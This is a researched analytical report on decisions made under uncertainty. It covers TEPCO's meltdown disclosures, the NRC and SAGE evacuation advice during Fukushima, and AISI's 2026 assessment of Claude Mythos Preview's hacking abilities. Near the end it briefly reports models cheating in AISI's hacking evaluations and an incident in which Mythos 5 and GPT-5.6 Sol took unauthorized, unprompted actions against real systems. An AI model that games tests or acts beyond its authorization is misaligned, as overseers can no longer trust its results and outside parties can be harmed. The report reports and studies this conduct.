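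In 2016, three lawyers appointed by TEPCO interviewed 70 people and found that Masataka Shimizu, the company's president in 2011, had ordered staff not to use the term "core meltdown". According to Nuclear Engineering International, an employee at the press conference passed Muto a memo from Shimizu that read, "By instruction of the prime minister's office, don't use 'core meltdown.'" Staff switched to "core damage". Naomi Hirose, TEPCO's president in 2016, told reporters, "I would say it was a cover-up," the Daily Herald reported.

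It is unclear whether the order came from the government. The lawyers thought officials had very likely pressured Shimizu, according to The Japan Times (2016), but they had no direct evidence, and both Kan and Edano denied it. TEPCO also had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But the government did interfere with TEPCO's announcements. Officials had scolded Shimizu for releasing a photograph of the wrecked Unit 1 building without telling them, and on the morning of the 14th they stopped a press release about rising pressure in Unit 3. NISA announced the news itself soon afterward.

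TEPCO's manual contained criteria for declaring a core meltdown, and by using them the company could have declared one within three days of the tsunami. Instead, it argued in 2011 that "meltdown" had no agreed definition and that it had never denied that one had occurred. The first point was reasonable as a comment on public debate, since people used the word for anything from a few melted pellets to fuel burning through the floor. But TEPCO also wrongly told a commission in Niigata Prefecture that it had no basis for judging whether a meltdown had occurred. It admitted the error only in February 2016, as its *Nuclear Safety Reform Plan Progress Report* (2016) describes.

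The order of 14 March does not explain everything that happened before it. In its 2012 chronology, TEPCO sorted its failures into mistaken beliefs, reluctance to publish, and delays while it consulted others. The first two kinds occurred from the first evening. The announcement that Unit 1's condenser was working was a mistake. At 05:14 the next morning, TEPCO concluded that radioactive material was leaking from the plant but did not announce this.

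TEPCO could not know how much fuel had melted or where it had gone. The damage percentages of 15 March did not show this, because TEPCO had estimated them from radiation inside the containments and presented them mainly as a measure of cracked or punctured fuel rods. But officials could have said that melting was likely and its extent unknown, much as NISA had on 12 March. TEPCO told the industry minister on 10 April that the cores of all three reactors had melted to an unknown extent. As a result, officials preferred the phrase "fuel pellet melt", although accounts differ on whether the minister or NISA's staff chose it.

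The first firm correction came on 12 May, after workers recalibrated Unit 1's gauge. The water was about 5 meters below the top of the fuel, lower than the bottom of the fuel rods. Three days later TEPCO published a simulation of the melting in Unit 1, and on 24 May it published results for all three reactors. These simulations also relied on assumptions rather than direct observation. For Units 2 and 3, they showed melted fuel damaging the reactor vessel only if engineers assumed that little of the emergency water had got in.

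### How much had escaped

The people living nearby needed to know the source term, the amount and kind of radioactive material released. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, to predict where such material would go and what doses it would cause. It relied on data from the plant, but the data stopped at 14:47 on 11 March, a minute after the earthquake. A relay device had lost mains power, and a cable installed the previous November was too short to connect it to the backup supply, according to the government's Investigation Committee in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*. A longer cable would have helped only briefly, because the government's data line failed about two hours later.

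Operators ran SPEEDI anyway, with an assumed release of one becquerel an hour. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) The results could show the plume's likely direction but not the dose. Government agencies therefore ignored them when planning evacuations, even though the direction alone could have helped them decide which way to send people.

Radiation measurements were also slow. On 12 March a military helicopter arrived in northern Japan to collect a survey team, but it left after ten minutes, before the team arrived. The science ministry did not make its first aerial survey until 25 March.

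Estimates of the total release kept changing for months. On 6 June NISA put it at 770,000 terabecquerels (trillions of becquerels) in the first six days, more than double its earlier figure. Claims Journal (2011) reports this as a rise from about a tenth of the Chernobyl release to about a sixth. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated 630,000 terabecquerels between 11 March and 5 April. Its figure was lower although it covered a period four times as long, so different methods or assumptions must explain the gap.

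The accident was finally rated 7, the highest level on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which only Chernobyl had reached before. Level 7 is a very broad category. By NISA's figures, Chernobyl released about six times as much radioactive material as Fukushima Daiichi.

### What the debris has shown

In its June 2011 report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Japan acknowledged that fuel might have melted through the reactor vessels. According to Power Magazine, this was the first official recognition of the possibility. By 30 November TEPCO believed that most of Unit 1's fuel had fallen into the containment and eroded about 70 centimeters of the concrete floor. It thought that much less fuel had escaped the vessels in Units 2 and 3. In a report published the same month, INPO still expected only limited melting and limited damage to the vessels.

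TEPCO was still investigating the accident more than a decade later. Its *The 6th Progress Report on the Investigation and Examination of Unconfirmed and Unsolved Issues* (2022) covers the location of the melted fuel, the method used to estimate core damage and the fall in Unit 2's containment pressure on the morning of 15 March.

Since then, TEPCO has obtained two samples of fuel debris from the floor beneath Unit 2's reactor, and laboratories had received material from the first by January 2025. The samples are direct evidence that fuel left the vessel. In June 2011, NISA could say only that this was possible. In a July 2025 progress report, TEPCO (2025) said it wanted to use the samples to work out how the debris formed and what conditions were like inside the core. Laboratories are measuring the debris's uranium isotopes, crystal structure and pores, partly to help engineers choose tools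 for removing the rest. In November 2025, more than 14 years after the accident, the analysis was continuing, according to TEPCO (2025).

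## Fukushima Daiichi from abroad: the Unit 4 fuel pool and the evacuation advice

Foreign governments had to decide whether to tell their citizens in Japan to leave while even TEPCO could not say what state its reactors were in. On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised Americans within 50 miles (80 kilometers) of Fukushima Daiichi to evacuate. Japan had ordered people to leave only within 20 kilometers. The same day, the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that a pool of used fuel at Unit 4 had no water in it.

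He was wrong about the pool, and the NRC took three months to correct him publicly. In Britain, SAGE, the scientific group that later advised on Omicron, had to judge whether Tokyo was safe. It also knew very little about the plant, but its conclusion turned out to be right.

### An explosion above an empty reactor

A spent fuel pool is a tank of water where used fuel cools after removal from the core. At Fukushima Daiichi, each reactor's pool was on an upper floor of its building, outside the steel containment. If a pool loses its water, the fuel can overheat and produce hydrogen, as it can in a reactor, but with less to stop radioactive material from escaping.

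Unit 4's fuel pool was the most worrying one at the plant. The reactor was shut down for maintenance, and workers had moved all its fuel into the pool by December 2010. The American Nuclear Society's *Status of Spent Fuel in the Unit 1 Through 6*, an appendix to the society's study of the accident, estimates that the fuel in this pool was giving off 2.26 megawatts of heat on 11 March, twice as much as in any other pool at the plant.

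The NRC was not very concerned about the fuel pools at first. In *Lessons from Fukushima*, Lochbaum (2012), who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compiled timelines of what NRC staff believed about the pools. The timelines show that an NRC official reported "no current issue" with them on 14 March. A briefing the next day also raised no concerns, but advised monitoring the pools because the plant had no power.

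Early on 15 March, an explosion wrecked the upper part of Unit 4's building. Hydrogen from the overheated cores of Units 1 and 3 had already blown up their buildings. Unit 4's reactor was empty, so the only fuel in the building was in the pool. Experts inferred that this fuel had produced the hydrogen and so must have been out of the water.

By the next day, NRC staff believed the pool had drained. In transcripts of their telephone calls, later released under the Freedom of Information Act and quoted by The Japan Times, an official said the pool's walls had "crumbled". One of the staff in Washington had complained on the first day, "We're dying in a sea of silence here." The staff there depended heavily on TEPCO's press releases and the news media.

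Jaczko gave Congress the same explanation in testimony that CNN (2011) broadcast, saying the NRC believed that uncovered fuel in the pool had caused a hydrogen explosion. Another CNN program showed him adding that "there is no water in the spent fuel pool" and that radiation levels were extremely high. He presented all this as the NRC's belief, but did not indicate that the belief rested mainly on an inference from the explosion.

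### How long the water should have lasted

Anyone who knew roughly how much heat the fuel produced could have checked whether the pool had had time to boil dry. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2.26 megajoules. A megawatt is one megajoule a second, so the fuel could boil away

2.26 MW ÷ 2.26 MJ/kg = 1 kilogram a second,

or about 86 tonnes a day. The American Nuclear Society gives the pool's dimensions as 12 by 7 meters, an area of 84 square meters, so the water would fall by about a meter a day. Before the earthquake there were 7 to 8 meters of water above the fuel, enough for about a week of boiling. (The society's dimensions in feet describe a somewhat larger pool, in which the water would last more than eight days.)

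The water also had to heat up before it could boil. The society reports a temperature of 84°C on 14 and 15 March. Lochbaum lists the same temperature at 04:08 on both days, so this may be one reading recorded under two dates. Either way, the pool was still below boiling point no more than about a day before the explosion. Japanese utilities included a reading from Unit 4's pool in their public information sheet of 16 March, which a pro-nuclear blog reproduced (Atomic Insights' *FEPC Information Sheet for Fukushima Daiichi on March 16 2011* (2011)).

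The NRC also had its own study, cited by the American Nuclear Society, which estimated how fast the water would boil away in a typical American pool holding fuel removed from the reactor 60 days earlier. The water would take 145 hours to fall to within three feet of the fuel. Unit 4's fuel had been out of the reactor for 105 days, and the building exploded less than 90 hours after the earthquake.

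So boiling could not have exposed the fuel before the explosion. Either the pool had leaked or the hydrogen had come from somewhere else. To anyone convinced that the hydrogen came from the pool, the calculation made a leak seem more likely. A leak of only about two liters a second would have lowered the water by 7 meters between the earthquake and the explosion, and a magnitude 9 earthquake could plausibly have cracked the pool.

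The pool's temperature was evidence against an early leak. Lochbaum puts it at 27°C just before the earthquake. In the 61 hours to early 14 March, the fuel produced enough heat to warm about 2,100 tonnes of water, more than the pool could hold, from 27°C to 84°C, so some of that heat must have gone into the concrete or escaped by evaporation. If most of the water had leaked away, the rest would have heated much faster and probably been boiling. This argument depends on one or two readings from a damaged plant, and a leak could still have started later.

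Press reports of a leak appeared on 16 and 17 March. According to one, workers believed the water level was lower than boiling could explain. The American Nuclear Society could not establish whether the reports came from measurements or from the assumption that the pool had produced the hydrogen. If they came from the assumption, they added no evidence.

In autumn 2011, investigators concluded that the hydrogen had probably come from Unit 3. Units 3 and 4 shared a vent system that normally carried gas through a filter to a tall stack. Without power, no fans drove the gas toward the stack, and some of Unit 3's hydrogen flowed back through the pipes into Unit 4's building.

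### Three months to a correction

Evidence that the pool held water appeared almost at once. When helicopters began dropping seawater on the plant on 17 March, TEPCO said it had found water still in Unit 4's pool and that the drops would therefore start with Unit 3, according to The Brad Blog's *‘We Could Not Delay Further’* (2011).

The NRC's team in Tokyo was not persuaded that the Unit 4 pool held water. In a call on 18 March, recorded in the NRC's *Japan's Fukushima Daiichi ET Audio File* (2011), the team's leader, Chuck Casto, discussed news reports that a video had confirmed it did. He had seen the video and said it "doesn't confirm anything". His team had so little access to TEPCO that it was trying to learn the company's plans through Japan's Ministry of Defense. TEPCO had also been unreliable about the reactors, so his distrust was understandable, but the company was right that the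 pool held water.

On 19 March the team was "fairly certain" that the pools at Units 3 and 4 were both dry, according to Lochbaum. It changed its mind about Unit 3 the next day. On 25 March the NRC's *RST Assessment of Fukushima Daiichi Units* (2011) still said that Unit 4's fuel had probably been partly uncovered soon after the accident, and attributed the hydrogen to this. It based this on the amount of heat the fuel produced, although that heat alone could not have boiled off enough water before the explosion. It also mentioned highly radioactive debris between Units 3 and 4 that might have been fuel thrown out of Unit 4's pool, but acknowledged that it could have come from Unit 3.

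Water from the pool provided better evidence. In mid-April, TEPCO found 93 becquerels of cesium-137 per cubic centimeter in Unit 4's pool. This was far more than before the accident, but the concentration in Unit 3's pool in early May was about 1,600 times Unit 4's. The Unit 4 sample also contained iodine-131, half of which decays every eight days. Unit 4's fuel had been out of the reactor for more than four months, so nearly all of its iodine-131 should have decayed. The iodine in the sample had almost certainly drifted over from the other units. A video from 8 May showed intact fuel racks and little debris.

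Bill Borchardt, the NRC's executive director for operations, announced the correction on 15 June, 13 weeks after Jaczko's testimony. He cited the video and water samples and said it was "unlikely that the pool ever went completely dry" (NRC, *Briefing on the Progress of the Task Force Review*, 2011). His wording did not rule out a partial loss of water.

### Where the 50 miles came from

The NRC at first thought Japan's evacuation zone was about right. On 13 March it described the standard American evacuation distance of 10 miles as roughly equivalent to Japan's 20 kilometers. After Japan advised people between 20 and 30 kilometers from the plant to stay indoors, the NRC said in a statement republished by ENEWSPF that these steps paralleled what it would suggest in the United States.

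On 16 March it recommended a zone with 16 times the area of Japan's. During the staff's discussion that day, Borchardt said, "if this happened in the U.S. we would go out to 50 miles," and Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the US naval reactor program, agreed with the NRC's assessment. The NRC explained in its announcement that American authorities consider protective action when people might receive more than 1 rem to the whole body or 5 rem to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives 0.62 a year.)

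Jaczko gave a fuller explanation in a June letter (NRC (2011)). Staff had used a computer program called RASCAL, with local weather data and "hypothetical, but not unreasonable" assumptions about damage to the fuel and containment. They found that a large release from the reactors or the pools could cause doses above the limits up to 50 miles away. The distance therefore didn't depend on Unit 4's pool alone. But Jaczko had told a congressional committee the day before the letter that concern about the pool was a factor, according to ENEWSPF's *Used Fuel Pool at Fukushima Did Not Go Dry, NRC Staff Concludes* (2011).

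NRC commissioner George Apostolakis questioned how the two RASCAL results attached to the announcement could give doses of around 5,000 rads (another unit of dose) half a mile from the plant. In a call on 18 March, recorded in the NRC's *Japan's Fukushima Daiichi ET Status Officer* (2011), a staff member explained that the program was at its limit. It assumed that someone would live at that spot for four years, and it was not designed for such short distances. A colleague suggested answering Apostolakis privately because raising the matter on a group call would be like "throwing raw meat" to the others. The explanation is reasonable for half a mile and doesn't show that the result for 50 miles was wrong, but the NRC had published figures that its own experts did not consider meaningful.

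### Britain's worst case for Tokyo

Sir John Beddington, the British government's chief scientific adviser, had to say whether British citizens should leave Tokyo. "We had almost no information at that time," he recalled in BCCJ Acumen's *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011). He convened SAGE on 13 March. *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013), a mailing-list post defending Beddington, reproduces the minutes. According to the minutes, the group was getting its information from websites and international organizations, and none directly from the Japanese authorities.

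SAGE worked out a "reasonable worst case", the usual starting point for British emergency planning. A British committee on modeling how airborne material spreads later ran an exercise for SAGE and found that its members expected to work this way (ADMLC, 2014). In SAGE's scenario, cooling fails, the reactor vessel bursts, and molten fuel reacts with the concrete below. An explosion throws radioactive material up to 500 meters into the air, the wind carries it toward Tokyo, and rain washes it to the ground there.

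Even then, SAGE expected very little material to reach Tokyo, more than 200 kilometers away. People could stay indoors while the material passed. The group also noted that the Soviet authorities had used a 30-kilometer zone after the Chernobyl fire, and that no evidence showed a larger one would have much reduced the harm from direct exposure. SAGE agreed unanimously that British citizens did not need to leave the Tokyo area.

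At its next meeting, SAGE considered a much larger release, from all three damaged reactors and from pools containing the equivalent of six reactor cores, and reached the same conclusion. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology (2011), the US and UK agreed that the risk to Tokyo was minimal, while France did not.

On 17 March, Britain made its travel advice more cautious, telling its citizens to "consider leaving" Tokyo and adopting the 80-kilometer zone around the plant. In the Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*, Beddington said the advice on Tokyo was due to disrupted transport and supplies, not radiation. The larger zone was a precaution, partly because of the pool at Unit 4.

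A press report, *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor* (Wright, 2011), gave a different explanation, that ministers had ordered the change because they felt misinformed. Beddington had described his worst case to the Cabinet on Tuesday 15 March, and one minister said that events had gone beyond it within 24 hours. That criticism was reasonable as far as the plant was concerned, because SAGE's first scenario left out the pools, but the scientists' conclusion about Tokyo had not changed.

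### Why the state of the plant mattered less in Tokyo

SAGE could advise on Tokyo without knowing whether a core had melted or a pool had drained, because it assumed the worst and asked what would happen 200 kilometers away. If even that did not justify evacuation, the advice would be the same however much of the assumed disaster had really happened. The effects at that distance depended mainly on the height of the plume, the weather and the distance itself, and scientists knew much more about these than about the plant.

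The NRC's calculation used the same method, also assuming a large release. At 50 miles the result was above the limit for protective action, which showed only that people might need to leave. To decide whether they should, the NRC had to judge how likely such a release was, which required knowing what was happening inside the plant. Britain had the same difficulty assessing the risk close to the plant. World Nuclear News' *UK advisor reassures on contamination fears* reports Beddington's earlier statement that even in the worst case "the problems are within 30 kilometres of the reactor". Within days his government was using 80 kilometres. The conclusion about Tokyo had a much larger margin for error.

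SAGE was nonetheless more confident than its evidence allowed. Its minutes described the additional effects of the pools in its second scenario as "unclear" because nobody knew exactly what the pools contained. On 18 March Beddington dismissed as implausible a case in which all the reactors and pools failed together and extreme weather carried the plume to Tokyo, although SAGE had considered something quite close to it. Japan's government had its own worst-case report that month, which included evacuating Tokyo, and officials kept it secret, according to media reports cited in *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (2025). The actual release was far smaller than in either government's worst case, so SAGE's advice turned out well, but its worst-case estimate was never tested.

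### Was the American advice a sensible precaution?

The best argument for the 50-mile advice is that the reactors were dangerous enough to justify it even without the pool. Fuel was melting in three of them, a much larger release was possible, and moving a fairly small number of foreigners would do little harm compared with leaving them in its path. Radiation surveys that began the day after the announcement found levels that could have led to a larger evacuation zone under US guidelines (Government Executive, *Japanese radiation levels could have triggered larger evacuation area under U.S. guidelines*, 2011). When the transcripts came out, NRC officials said their estimates of the total release had been substantially correct, because the three reactors had released about as much as they expected.

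Britain adopted the same distance, but this is weaker support because Beddington had discussed it with American scientists and both governments were worried about the same pool.

Critics said calling an evacuation "conservative" ignores the harm it does. Atomic Insights' *Focus on food, water, shelter* made this argument in March 2011, when many people in the region had just lost their homes to the tsunami. The advice applied only to Americans, but Japanese families could hear it too. CNN's program pointed out that people in a shelter in Fukushima were closer to the plant than the US government considered safe. If Japan had followed the American example, it would have had to evacuate an area 16 times as large during a disaster.

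The mistake about the pool also distracted the NRC. Lochbaum points out that the agency gave one fuel pool a higher priority than three reactors in worse condition than Three Mile Island's ever was. He wanted American plants to keep less fuel in their pools, so he had no reason to play down the danger of fuel pools.

On balance, the advice was defensible for Americans who could leave easily. But Jaczko should have told Congress that the pool might be dry and that his staff could not confirm it, and he could still have recommended the same distance. Lochbaum was also concerned that the US had publicly contradicted the government in charge of the emergency. Several American states had asked whether the NRC would contradict their governors in the same way, and he proposed that the agency rehearse such a disagreement in its regular emergency exercises.

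## Claude Mythos Preview: an AI model assessed in its first week

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the British government was much better informed than it had been in the first week of the Fukushima accident, when nobody could look inside the reactors. This time AISI could set the model tasks and watch what it did. AISI published its assessment on 13 April, and ministers used it to warn businesses two days later.

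Anthropic claimed that the model was far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of them. In tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public and instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 companies and other organizations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Some critics called the restrictions overblown or a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A government test was valuable because Anthropic had an interest in making its model look powerful.

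### When did AISI get the model?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had started its work before 7 April. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its post from 13 May, describes the April work as "pre-deployment testing". The work therefore doesn't show the very high level of preparedness a government would need to fully assess a new model in six days, starting from nothing.

Anthropic's system card, dated 7 April, supports this because it already includes results from unnamed outside testers who had an early version of the model. They found that it was the first model to complete a private simulation of an attack on a company network, that it failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, and that it would probably do better with more computing power. AISI published the same findings six days later. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers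 lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. The unnamed testers were therefore almost certainly from AISI.

The date AISI got access is not public. In January, a minister told Parliament that the government does not say which models AISI can use, for commercial and security reasons (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's staff first got an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If AISI got the model no earlier than that, it needed at most seven weeks from first access to publication. That is still fast, but the six days cover only the time between the announcement and the publication of AISI's results.

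Anthropic chose to give AISI this head start. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched a later model, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before.

### Puzzles and a simulated network

AISI gave the model two kinds of test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first was a set of separate hacking puzzles, each requiring the model to find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts the puzzles into four levels of difficulty. No model could solve any at the expert level before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

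The second was the simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker has to get data out of a protected internal database on a fictional company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

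The simulation is harder than a single puzzle about as difficult as one of its steps, because an attacker has to get through every step. An attacker with a 96% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would complete the whole attack only about 27% of the time (0.96^32). At 98% per step, it would succeed about 52% of the time. Real models can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of completed attacks.

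Ten attempts is also a small sample. The three successes clearly showed that the model could complete the attack, but they are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### What AISI was willing to conclude

AISI's main conclusion was that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

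The result was also a lower bound, because the average number of completed steps was still rising when the model reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt. (This assumes that the model completed the steps as intended. In July AISI reported cheating by models in all of its hacking evaluations, though that does not show that cheating affected the April results.)

AISI was just as careful about the model's one clear failure. The model had not completed the second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. But it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that an attacker has to get through first, so AISI pointed out that the failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. Anthropic drew a bolder conclusion in its system card, writing that the failure put a limit on how large the improvement was. Within weeks, a newer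 version of the model had completed Cooling Tower.

### From a test result to a warning

On 15 April, Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, its security minister, sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. About a week later, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services, saying AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws.

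Both described the same assessment. AISI had reported "continued improvement" on the puzzles and "significant improvement" in the simulated attacks, so each description fits half of the results. The ministers' description was more accurate, because completing a long attack without help matters more in practice than a better score on separate puzzles, and later tests also showed a large advance. But neither the ministers nor Ofcom's summary of the finding mentioned that the simulated network had no defenders.

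The ministers were less accurate about the trend. They wrote that, according to AISI, the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's figure was only for the length of one kind of hacking task that the best models could reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Doubling every four months, as the ministers wrote, would mean eightfold growth.

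The advice in the letter did not depend on the exact figure. Ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a government-backed certificate for basic security and sign up for a free warning service. These measures also protect against ordinary criminals, so companies would have benefited even if Mythos had proved weaker than it seemed. SAGE's advice on Tokyo likewise did not depend on the exact state of the reactors.

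The Record reported that week that some people, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, thought the early claims risked overstating the immediate threat. Earlier AI tools had prompted similar warnings.

### A stronger version in May

The first assessment was soon out of date. On 13 May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in the meantime.

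| Model | Company network: attacks completed | Cooling Tower: attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three completed attacks to six could easily be due to chance. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no model had done it before.

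Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the companies in Project Glasswing had been using the newer version since 7 April. AISI's first results therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use when they were published. AISI had accurately reported what it tested, and its "at least" allowed for a more capable model. But a reader who assumed the April scores described the model Anthropic had just given to dozens of companies would have underestimated that model.

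The trend also became harder to measure. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's February estimate, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth, because its puzzles had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens to keep scores comparable with older models' scores. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

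The February estimate seems fairly solid. When any single model was left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. But AISI had human timings for just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

### Was it really better than GPT-5.5?

In spring 2026, some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe even though it did about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence and published its findings on 11 June.

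It found two reasons why the models had looked so similar. Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, as AISI's results also show. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, meaning the best models already scored close to the maximum. In Anthropic's own tests, for example, Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles from a public set called Cybench on each of ten tries. A much better model could not have scored higher, so such a test cannot show how far apart two strong models are.

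Harder tests released later showed a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On one, they scored 57.2 and 40.7 respectively, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model, scored 38.1.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, into one index. It then fitted a straight line to the progress of leading models since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview released in April was about seven months ahead of this trend, at roughly the level predicted for the best model in November. The 90% confidence interval was 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

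These figures are good evidence of a jump, but its size is uncertain. Much of the evidence came from four sets of tests, including AISI's simulations and one set that Anthropic had built itself. Anthropic's work with the Firefox browser also suggests a jump. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed those flaws and reran the test. The test left out some of the browser's normal defenses.

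### Finding flaws or spending more on the search?

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, even though its count of recorded flaws had risen sharply. It counted the serious flaws that 21 major organizations using the model had publicly recorded. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above.

These organizations were also searching much harder than before. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. If a company spends far more looking for flaws, it will find more even with an older tool. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the extra searching, someone would have to test an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

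There were signs that older models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the older tools had already found nearly everything. That is plausible, but it would make curl a poor test of the new model, because even a much better tool would have little left to find.

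XBOW, a security company, made a fairer comparison. According to The Decoder, it found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the program's source code. But Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money. A buyer with a fixed budget might therefore not have noticed much difference.

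Epoch AI thought the model's main advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That would matter because engineers have to check each report before they can fix anything.

### Washington's first weeks

While AISI was publishing its results, the US government was holding the emergency meetings that IFP described, and some US agencies had much more access to the model than others.

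The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when the company refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously meant for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. A judge blocked the measure in March, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was nevertheless using Mythos Preview by 19 April.

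On 21 April Axios reported that CISA, the agency that had led the response to Log4Shell, did not have access to Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do. Commerce's testing center, CAISI, was reportedly trying it out. CISA had lost much of its capacity over the previous year, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil there had slowed the agency down.

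The delay continued long after the emergency meetings. In June, Defense One (2026) noted reports that CISA was about to get access to the model. Technology officials at other agencies were complaining privately that the White House's cyber office had not told them how to use it. By 7 July, three months after Anthropic's announcement, CISA was using the model to check government code for flaws.

CISA did not need its own copy of the model to issue a warning. British ministers wrote to businesses after one government body had tested it, and CISA could have relied on CAISI or AISI in the same way. But without access, CISA could not use the model to search federal systems for flaws. Dozens of private companies were using it to look for flaws during those months.

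By mid-June, Anthropic had launched two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the government was acting much more forcefully. According to a member of the House of Lords, quoted in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump gave the company less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. A British minister confirmed in the same debate that both models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

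### Did the attacks come?

Nobody appears to have published a count of real attacks in the second half of 2026 that used Mythos Preview or models of similar ability, or a count of real attacks that exploited Log4Shell.

The clearest documented case from those months was the accident in AISI's own testing. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. The models had open internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 separate unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no resulting harm. The incident shows that such models can act against real targets without anyone telling them to, but it is not evidence that criminals were using them.

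Even if there was no wave of attacks, the April warnings could still have been right. Anthropic was worried about what would happen if anyone could use the model, and it let only a few people use it. Companies also repaired many flaws. As with the British scenarios for Omicron, the warning changed the conditions it was based on. GPT-5.5 is a somewhat better test because it was widely available. Its release did not lead to a disaster, but GPT-5.5 was weaker than the version of Mythos Preview that companies were using.

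Restricting one model protects people only until attackers can get something similar elsewhere. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend. GLM-5.2, one of the Chinese models AISI tested, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, one of the harder tests.

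## DeepSeek R1 and V4 Pro: government assessment after eight months and after one week

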